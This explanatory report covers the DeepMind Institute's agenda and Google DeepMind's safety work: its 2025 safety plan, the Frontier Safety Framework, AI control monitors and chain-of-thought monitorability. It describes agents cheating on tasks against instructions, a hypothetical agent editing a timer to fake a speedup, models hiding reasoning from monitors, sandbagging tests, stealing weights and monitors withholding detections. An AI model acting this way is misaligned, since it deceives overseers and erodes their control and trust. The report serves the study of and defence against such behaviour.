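# The DeepMind Institute's research agenda: building AGI safely and governing communities of AI agents

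## What is the DeepMind Institute, and what does it plan to study?

The DeepMind Institute (DMI) is a platform for essays and research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities. Researchers from Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, launched it on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026) reported that day in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public and to show how widely researchers' views differ. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, calls it a think tank inside the company, which is probably the nearest familiar category.

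The institute's three directors all hold senior posts at Google or Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and is Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. He is also the institute's managing editor. Demis Hassabis, also a co-founder, chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

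Researchers from Google DeepMind, Google and the wider research community may publish on the platform. In the launch essay, the directors write that contributors "will not always agree, and they will likely change their minds" as more evidence comes in. They treat this as a reason for having an institute, because they think society needs a broad debate before it can reach a consensus on AGI. 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026) describes the purpose as organising the disagreements among researchers and companies over AGI's risks and development. The essays do not represent Google's views. "Agenda" here therefore means a list of subjects on which contributors may well reach opposite conclusions.

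### Models, agents and misalignment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Last year's frontier model usually no longer qualifies, because stronger ones have appeared. Much of the argument around the institute's launch concerned one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, browsing or messaging. A person reads a chatbot's answer before anything else happens, whereas an agent may act, check the result and act again hundreds of times, and the person in charge may see only the outcome. When many agents interact, they form a community of agents. A laboratory might build one deliberately by setting a hundred agents to work on the same research problem. One can also form unplanned, such as when one company's purchasing agent deals with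 another's sales agent on a marketplace neither company runs.

Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly or systematically acts against what its developers intended. This excludes ordinary errors, such as a slip in a long multiplication. A model that sees a way to cheat and takes it, despite clear instructions not to, is more plausibly misaligned. Constantin (2026) reported an experiment of this kind in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. DeepMind researchers told 100 agents not to cheat on a set of mathematical conjectures, and 14% cheated anyway.

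### The research priorities

In the launch essay, *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, the directors name these priorities:

- the safe creation of AGI;
- rules and oversight for communities of AI agents;
- the effects of AGI on science, education, the economy, policy and philosophy.

On safety, the directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as existing concerns, and add "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems." The first two are risks of misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to break into a network or design a pathogen, and the model may do exactly what its user asked. Loss of control is a worry about the system itself. A self-improving system would do some or all of the research that produces its successor, so a flaw in its aims could pass from one generation to the next faster than people could find it. DeepMind seems to have such systems in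 mind, as Constantin notes that in August 2026 one of its executives had linked spending on AI to machines that improve themselves.

Communities of agents need a heading of their own because a group of agents can cause harm even when each one is safe. For example, if thousands of agents each tried to book the same scarce medical appointment for their owners, together they could bring the booking system down. No agent would have acted against its developer's intentions, and an inspector who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and has no single culprit, is called structural risk. Work on aligning a single model does not obviously address it.

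The remaining priority covers most of social life, and press reports divided it up differently. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Legg's interview with the *Financial Times*, lists science, education, society, policy, philosophy and human wellbeing, but not the economy. The institute has published on both the economy and wellbeing. Its directors also regard AI's effects as international. Manyika told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", since everybody will use the technology. Legg similarly said that a scientific breakthrough in China, Japan or the United States advances the same frontier.

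### Which priorities have essays

On launch day, the DeepMind Institute's home page carried an introduction by its directors and four essays. *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, argues that people should keep the ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) asks which transformations of society people should want. Hassabis's essay, *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, had already appeared on the social network X and proposes a framework for testing frontier models.

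Stephen Cave, of the University of Cambridge, was the only one of these authors from outside Google. Like Hassabis's proposal, two of the other essays are older than the institute. The page for Jacobs and Imas's essay is dated 9 July 2026 and the page for Cave's is dated 4 September, which suggests that preparations had been under way for at least two months.

None of the launch essays dealt with communities of agents. Eight days after the launch, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argued in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as a society of agents. On 29 October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) returned to economics in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* The institute's list then had eleven entries, including the introduction. The list has no subdivisions, so the table groups the essays by subject, though a few could fit in more than one row.

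| Priority | At the launch, 16 September 2026 | Added by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe creation of AGI | Shah and Dragan, *The case for reasoning transparency* | None |
| Communities of agents | None | Bratton and colleagues, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, 24 September; *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* |
| Economy | Jacobs and Imas, *Economic Policy for AGI* | Imas and colleagues, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, 29 October |
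| Science | None | *Bending the Curve of Discovery* |
| Policy | Hassabis, *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* | *The case for global benefit from AI* |
| Philosophy | Cave, *Principles for a New Utopianism* | *What is work for?* |
| Education | None | None |

Education is the only stated priority without its own essay, though an essay on work or science may touch on it. The short list of safety essays is more surprising, because the safe creation of AGI comes first on the agenda. Hassabis's proposal on testing and the essay on cheating agents are partly about safety, but only Shah and Dragan's essay deals directly with how developers might keep a single powerful model under observation, and it covers just one method.

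Economics seems to have the most settled programme. Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both essays in that row and described the October one in a Substack note as the first in a series of projects from the group. Global access is harder to date, because Curi counted it among the themes of the first publications, but the launch-day home page did not yet list an essay on it.

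### What the institute means by AGI

The directors define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. A system could outdo every living mathematician and still fall short if it could not reliably do some simple task that most people manage without thinking. The definition also seems not to require physical skill, so a system could qualify without a body.

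The institute's definition uses the brain only to identify the abilities an AGI should have, and leaves open how a machine might come to have them. Some early definitions leaned towards requiring an AGI to work as a brain does. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a survey of AGI definitions from Google DeepMind, discusses one that required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. It argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, succeeded without learning as people do, so similarity to the brain's inner processes does not seem necessary. The institute's definition avoids this objection and is close to how Legg has long used the term. Legg and Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, popularised "AGI" among computer scientists in 2001, and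 the survey classes their usage under human-level performance on cognitive tasks.

The definition lacks a checklist. Psychologists have not agreed on a list of the brain's cognitive capabilities, and "shows" could mean anything from a single success to dependable performance. Two people could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given model meets it.

The directors think that AGI is close but has not arrived. They write in the launch essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be closed ..." According to the Developpez.com article, they find current systems lacking in consistency and creativity. An inconsistent model may solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. This matters a good deal for agents, because a small failure rate at each step adds up over a task of several hundred steps.

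Legg's personal forecast of when AGI will arrive is more cautious than the joint essay. 凤凰网 reports that he stands by an earlier prediction of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. In the Substack note, Imas describes minimal AGI as one of several thresholds that the October essay defines by their effect on the economy. Such a threshold could be reached earlier or later than one based on a list of mental abilities.

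### Had AGI already arrived?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just declared that the world was now in the AGI era, following the company's release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra's abilities as evidence. Legg told the *Financial Times* that any such declaration was premature.

According to 凤凰网, Legg judged Astra by OpenAI's definition of AGI rather than the institute's own. OpenAI had defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. This is in some ways a lower bar than the institute's, since it requires most tasks rather than all capabilities and counts only work that somebody would pay for. A model might meet this standard while still failing at some basic tasks. Legg conceded that the new models do some impressive things and said it was unclear whether Astra met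 OpenAI's standard, but personally thought it did not.

This is a reasonable position, but it rests on Legg's judgement. Settling the matter would require an estimate of how much economically valuable cognitive work Astra can do, and neither side of the exchange, as reported, offered one. Imas writes that the broader economy looks almost unchanged despite exponential growth in what agents can do, partly because economic change depends on how whole organisations use AI and compete with one another. If Imas is right, the lack of visible economic change is only weak evidence that AGI isn't here.

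Legg has a stronger case under the institute's definition, under which a single lasting gap in basic abilities is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. The directors say that several remain. None of the three men was a disinterested judge, since OpenAI sells access to Astra, Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, and Legg works for a competitor.

Four days before the launch, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry must slow down. Legg called the proposal to slow the release of frontier models without pausing development "worth considering", but said that how to do it still needed serious discussion. He said that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and that the industry could not let them get ahead of its safety measures.

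## What had Google DeepMind already done to make AGI safe?

Google DeepMind had worked on AI safety for most of a decade before the institute opened, and two documents set out its approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is a research plan for keeping very capable models from causing severe harm. The Frontier Safety Framework contains the company's rules for testing new models and deciding what to do when one becomes dangerous. The research plan and the institute have people in common. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, the first and last of the plan's thirty authors, wrote the launch essay on reasoning transparency, and Legg is also an author of the plan.

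### History: 2017 and 2018

DeepMind's early safety research mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward may not capture what the designer wants, which researchers call a specification problem. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt could cover its camera. Robustness problems arise when an agent that behaved well in training stops doing so when it meets new conditions or an opponent.

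In November 2017 DeepMind researchers released a set of small grid games for studying both problems. In the specification games, the agent saw one score while the researchers used a hidden score to measure what they actually wanted. Standard learning agents tended to do well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one.

The same year, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, including Legg and Dario Amodei, tried training agents without hand-written rewards. People picked the better of two short video clips of an agent. A second neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. This method, reward modelling, works only if people can tell which clip is better. In 2018 a DeepMind group proposed using trained agents to help people judge tasks too difficult to judge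 unaided, then using those judgements to train the next agents. The 2025 plan relies on a version of this idea.

### The assumptions behind the 2025 plan

Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm, which they define as an incident bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, and human extinction is clearly above it. For most technologies, they favour releasing a product in stages and fixing problems as they appear. That approach fails when the first failure could be catastrophic, so developers have to take precautions based on little evidence and accept that some will prove unnecessary or even counterproductive.

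The plan covers a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system might not meet the institute's stricter definition of AGI, but it could still be dangerous in the ways the plan describes.

Four assumptions shape the choice of methods:

- AI will not necessarily stop at human level. People alone could not supervise a system that is much more capable than they are, so AI has to help with the supervision.
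- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though the authors are highly uncertain. They therefore prefer methods that developers can add to today's training process at short notice.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development. People might then have very little time to react to a new problem, and AI might have to do more of the safety research.
- Progress will be roughly continuous, without large jumps in general capability when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually.

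The last assumption is probably the most important. If capabilities grow in small steps, researchers can try a method on this year's model and find the method's flaws before they depend on it. If a chatbot's immediate successor could do every job in the economy, researchers would learn very little from tests on the chatbot. The authors concede that they would probably miss some major problem in that case.

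Progress that is continuous in this sense could still leave little time to respond. It could be smooth relative to computing power and research effort while those inputs grew explosively, so a developer might pass through several "small" steps in a month. The authors accept this possibility, which is one reason they want methods ready in advance.

### Misalignment and structural risk

The plan sorts risks by what causes the harm, because different causes call for different remedies:

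- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions. It might give confident answers that it knows to be wrong but that its overseers can't fault.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.
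- Structural risks: harm comes out of interactions, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

These areas overlap. For example, a misaligned model could recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a bias that works more like an instinct, and a model that training has led to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Under a narrower definition, a model could do serious damage because it believed this was right, and count as merely mistaken.

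Under the definition of structural risk, a useful test is whether fixing one system would have prevented the harm. Suppose a dozen banks each run a trading agent told to sell when prices drop sharply. One drop sets off all twelve, and their sales push prices down further. The risk is structural because every agent has done what its bank wanted, and replacing any one of them would leave eleven others to cause much the same crash. Failures involving many agents are not always structural, though. The cheating in DeepMind's experiment with mathematical conjectures took place in a community of agents, but it was misalignment because each cheat broke an explicit instruction.

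Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They set structural risks aside because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a single developer can't create.

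### Training a model well

A developer's first defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. This requires good feedback, which becomes harder to give as models improve. Few people could tell whether an unusual move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was good. It is similarly hard to judge a long program or a new mathematical argument written by a model.

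Amplified oversight uses AI to improve the feedback. The aim is a judgement as good as one a person would reach if they fully understood why the system produced its output and had unlimited time to reflect. In one version, training rewards two copies of a model for pointing out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Suppose one copy writes a ten-thousand-line program with a security hole. The judge would probably never find the hole alone, but the other copy has an incentive to find and explain it, so the judge only has to check a few lines. The judge then marks the program down, and that verdict is used in training.

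The method depends on the hypothesis that every question too hard for people can be broken into questions they can handle. It also seems to require that flaws be easier to expose than to hide, which is plausible for a bug in a program but less obviously true for a biased forecast. People may be systematically wrong even about fairly simple questions, in which case researchers would have to model the bias and correct for it. Two copies of the same model are also likely to have the same blind spots.

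Good feedback then has to change the model's behaviour. Existing reinforcement learning may be enough, though written criticism might teach a model more than a score alone. A harder problem is that a model that behaved well throughout training can still behave badly in a new situation. In what Shah and colleagues call robust training, developers try to find such situations in advance. Automated attackers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, developers add those cases to the training, and training continues after release. Shah and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to show that the search has covered enough situations.

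### Limiting the damage if training fails

Because training will leave gaps in the model's safety, the plan adds a defence that does not depend on the model behaving well. Borrowing from computer security, it treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee with a badge who might be stealing. The company gives the model access only to what its task requires, runs it in a closed-off environment, and logs what it does.

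Other AI systems do most of the monitoring, since people could not read everything. A monitor that uses little compute checks all of the output and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more. Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, as long as that text stays informative. Developers may want to avoid training a model on a monitor's verdicts, because a model that loses reward whenever it is caught could learn to hide its behaviour. Monitors may themselves be misaligned and withhold what they detect. That failure would involve two AI systems but still count as misalignment, because replacing the monitor would fix it.

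Developers can test this second defence, which researchers call AI control, without first knowing whether a model is misaligned. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, instructs or retrains the model to attempt something harmful. If the safeguards stop the model's best attempts, they should also stop a model that became misaligned on its own. This assumes that a model directed by a red team attempts harm as cleverly as a misaligned one would, which may not hold.

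Developers would gather such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The easiest argument is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought this was true of current models but might not be for much longer. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, records Google DeepMind's conclusion that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had reached neither of the framework's two levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern a model's ability to scheme against its overseers. Once a model passes such levels, the developer has to base its argument on supervision or on the incentives in the model's training. The strongest argument would come from understanding the model's internal workings, which Shah and colleagues think is still far off.

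Google DeepMind began applying the insider approach to its own research agents in 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a 35-page roadmap for doing so, which acknowledges that researchers may never fully solve alignment. Google DeepMind (2026) reviewed a million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the events its monitors flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, without adversarial intent.

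### What the plan leaves out

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi praised Google for writing down and sharing its plan at all, since outsiders can only criticise a plan they can read. The plan is also fairly open about how much it omits. It postpones dealing with new risks from superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time. It also leaves out governance, which it calls "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Governance matters because, for example, if one developer protects its models and a competitor doesn't, an attacker can use the competitor's.

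Of the plan's omissions, structural risk matters most for the institute, and the institute's second priority, communities of agents, covers part of it. Google DeepMind researchers had already begun to study agent economies and AGI distributed across many systems, and the institute has since published essays on the subject. But structural risk also includes harm that arises among people and organisations, such as a race in which every laboratory cuts its safety testing because the others have. Rules for agents would not prevent this kind of harm, so the institute would have to address it through its policy work. The plan left structural risks out because addressing them often requires new institutions, which the DeepMind Institute can propose but can't set up alone.

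The technical work helps a little in the meantime. If developers learn to align models to any target they choose, governments could require targets that take other people's agents into account. In the banking example, a regulator could tell all twelve banks to have their agents sell more slowly.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google uses the framework to put its strategy against misuse into practice, and the framework also covers some risks from misalignment. Its central concept is the critical capability level (CCL), a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. To set these levels, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities it would need. Version 3.1, which Google published on 17 April 2026, added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but less than severe harm. The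 table gives the levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Area | Type of level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tracked | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical | Helps such groups enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
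| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None specified |
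| Acceleration of AI research | Critical | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Critical | Can replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security numbers follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and describe how well a model's weights are protected. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Google added Level 2+, which has extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

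The only level that covers misalignment alone is a tracked one. At the critical levels, Google combines misalignment with AI research because it reasons that a model able to speed up or take over the development of its successors would worsen misalignment, misuse and structural risks. No level applies to a group of agents from different developers. Google tests models together with the tools and software that people are likely to build around them, but assessing one company's model would not reveal the trading crash described above.

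### Testing a model, and what happens at a threshold

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Its "early warning evaluations" test the model on specific threats, with extra computing power and supporting software, to estimate how close it is to each critical level. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which should be low enough that a model triggers the alert at one assessment before it could reach the critical level by the next. Later versions need a new assessment only if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier judgement. Some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may not need one.

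Google's tests of whether a model can help with a weapon have to err on the side of caution, because an outside attacker might work much harder than Google's testers to get that help. For AI research, Google may instead look at whether its own research has sped up, because it does not expect outsiders to put in much more effort than it does itself.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold instead. When a model reaches a critical level, Google needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external release. If the critical level is for AI research, the same condition also applies to high-risk uses inside the company.

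Reaching a level does not by itself stop Google from developing a model further. In the misuse areas, it doesn't restrict internal use either, because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. The framework therefore mostly sets conditions for release.

When deciding whether to release a model, Google also considers what competitors have already done. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for the rest, and no single company could fix that by changing its own behaviour. This fits the 2025 plan's definition of a structural risk. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that its recommended security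 levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

### Four versions in two years

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* initially covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research when it was introduced in May 2024. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025. It addressed both misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its misalignment from its developers, according to a summary in the AGORA policy database, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, which defined the critical levels more sharply and explained more fully how the company assesses risk. By then the framework covered harmful manipulation, no longer listed autonomy separately, and still took an exploratory approach to misalignment, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

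Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and added the tracked levels. This was sensible because older versions had few provisions for a model that was worrying but not yet catastrophic. The tracked level for stealth is especially relevant to the safety cases in the 2025 plan. Once a model reaches it, Google can no longer rely on the model's inability to undermine human control and must periodically reassess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company.

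### The framework and Gemini

The framework got its worst publicity when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the usual safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. According to a later Fortune article, Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version. By then it had published a six-page model card, a summary of the model and its tests. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called the card's information about safety evaluations "meager". Google's defence depends on treating the first release as provisional, which is a weak argument on safety grounds because people could already use the model.

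Google has published much more since, including a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model card for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google released the model with safeguards active and had warning that a successor might reach the critical level, which is the purpose of an alert threshold.

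Google put tighter limits on Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold the model, its most powerful, from the public for the time being. In October, Dragan and Popa, who also co-wrote the 2025 plan, presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long and covers the model's alignment as well as its dangerous capabilities. It examines whether a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would make every other result less reliable.

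Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI had begun to automate some parts of it, with people still involved. That seems to put Argon below the critical level for acceleration. The finding deserves some caution because Google was judging its own productivity, and a speed-up could be hard to see while people are still the bottleneck at a few steps.

Google also restricted its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Only selected cybersecurity defenders had access when Google announced the model on 28 October, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google planned a wider release after gathering feedback and improving the safeguards. The 2025 plan recommends this kind of restriction for models with dangerous capabilities. The restriction gives defenders some time to repair weaknesses before attackers can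 use the same model.

Outside tests suggest that the safeguards on the Gemini 4 family block most harmful requests but not all. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of failing to block a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At 5.7%, an attacker who made twelve independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, though in practice repeated attempts might resemble one another or get the account suspended. Neon also cheated in 8% of runs on ordinary agent tasks. These scores do not show whether Neon could help enough to cause severe harm, which is what the critical levels concern.

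The most basic criticism is that Google judges the safety of its own models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but finds its external accountability limited and its governance section, which is a single paragraph, thin. Google concedes in the framework that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of measuring these risks is still developing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) also pointed to its internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews safety assessments, and to outside testers of Gemini 3 such as Apollo Research. This answers only part of the criticism, because outside testers can give Google evidence it would not have found itself, but under version 3.1 Google still decides whether a risk is acceptable.

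## Can people keep reading how an AI reasons?

The monitors in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan depend partly on a readable chain of thought. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping it readable in *The case for reasoning transparency*. Shah heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to a 2026 interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, so he can do more than most essayists to persuade at least one developer to follow the advice.

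The argument has four main steps:

- Today's models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.
- People and other AI systems can read that text and look for signs of scheming or deception.
- New kinds of model could do the same reasoning without writing it down.
- Developers choose what kind of model to build, so this loss is not inevitable.

Shah and Dragan conclude that developers should either cap a model's opaque serial depth or prove that a less transparent system is equally monitorable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computation a model can perform without leaving a readable trace. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

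The claim about hard tasks has good theoretical support. The claim that developers can avoid losing readable reasoning is probably the weakest step, because less readable designs can make a model better and ordinary training improvements also seem to reduce how much a model needs to write down.

### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, a transformer sends the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. It then adds the new token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can get from a high layer back to a low one only as a written token.

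This limits how many steps in a row a model can take before it writes something, though it can do a lot at once. For example, a model could in principle check a thousand receipts for missing signatures simultaneously, since no receipt depends on another. But it has to work out a long line of chess moves in order, because each reply depends on the position the previous move created. If the model runs out of layers halfway through, it has to write down its progress. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person jotting down their working on a hard maths problem.

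Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) support this point with complexity theory in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. If some widely believed conjectures are true, a computer can solve certain problems in a reasonable time, but no system can solve them in a small number of sequential steps, however much it does in parallel. One of these problems is planning when each action changes the situation that follows. This is encouraging for oversight, because an AI agent that set out to sabotage a long project would probably have to plan.

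The theory shows only that a model must write something, which might in principle be gibberish. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors explain separately why the text is readable. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, so it learns to use words roughly as people do, and this carries over into its chain of thought. Later training on reasoning problems weakens this effect somewhat, because it rewards any text that leads to a correct answer. The researchers think imitation has had the larger influence so far, but that this may change if developers do much more reasoning training.

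### What an overseer can catch

A model is scheming when it secretly pursues aims that its developers don't want while appearing to cooperate. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent finds that it can edit the timer instead. In a log of its actions, the edit may look like routine maintenance. But if the agent has written in its reasoning that nobody is likely to check the timer, a monitor that reads this can stop the agent before it makes the edit. Some agents in DeepMind's mathematics experiment decided to cheat on their task, and a monitor can stop that too if the agent writes down its decision first.

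The best-known statement of this case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about forty researchers at competing laboratories and outside groups. It describes the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Dragan and Shane Legg co-wrote the paper, and Tomek Korbak thanked Shah as an adviser in his talk about it, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The paper recommends that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. It is a position paper with no new experiments, so its weight comes from its reasoning and its unusual mix of signatories, who include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

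Korbak and his co-authors distinguish between tasks for which a model has to reason in text and tasks for which it only tends to. A model may need pages of working to plan how to steal its own weights, but it can probably lie in answer to a yes-or-no question without writing anything first. Monitoring the chain of thought is therefore better suited to catching elaborate misconduct than quick misconduct. Elaborate misconduct is arguably more dangerous, though an agent with enough access might do serious damage with a single short command.

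### Measuring hidden reasoning

To measure how much a model can do between readable tokens, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors break its computation into very simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They call the result a circuit. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path, since operations on different paths can happen at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, for example, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. They don't count layers because "layer" has no fixed meaning, and a developer could reduce the count by merging two layers into one.

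They then mark some points in the circuit as readable. These normally include the user's input, the model's answer and every written token in between. For a readable point *u*, let *f(u)* be the function that computes it from the readable points that feed into it. The definition is then:

- Depth of *f(u)* = the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes *f(u)*.
- Opaque serial depth = the largest such depth over all readable points *u*.

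Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, a model doesn't count as deeper merely because its code is inefficient. The definition also excludes enormous circuits by allowing size to grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the model. Otherwise, one could replace any model with a giant table of every possible input and its answer, which would make a model that reasons at length look shallow.

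Nobody can search every possible circuit, so researchers calculate an upper bound from one circuit that they know works. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a standard transformer gains very little hidden depth from longer text.

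Suppose that one model has 100 layers and must write a token after each pass through them. Another has the same 100 layers but loops through them 50 times before it writes each token, so it can take 5,000 layer-steps out of sight. These numbers are invented, and they count layers because layers are easier to follow than single operations. If a problem requires 20,000 layer-steps in a row, the first model needs at least 200 passes and leaves about 200 tokens, the length of a substantial paragraph. The looping model leaves only four tokens, or perhaps three words. Both have done the same amount of sequential reasoning, but an overseer could follow a plan in the paragraph and would learn almost nothing from the three words.

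The looping model might still write out more of its reasoning than it has to, if its training encouraged this. Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, which may be much more than it actually does.

The table shows how the bound grows for several designs, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It leaves out constant factors. *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values in the model's internal state for each token, and *C* the number of steps in its hidden chain of thought.

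| Design | What happens between readable points | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Information goes up through the layers once | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Information goes up through the layers and also along the text, one token at a time | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | The model feeds its internal state back to its first layer in place of a written token | *L* × *C* (log *T* + log *D*) |
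| Persistent unreadable memory | The model stores internal states and builds on them in later conversations | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

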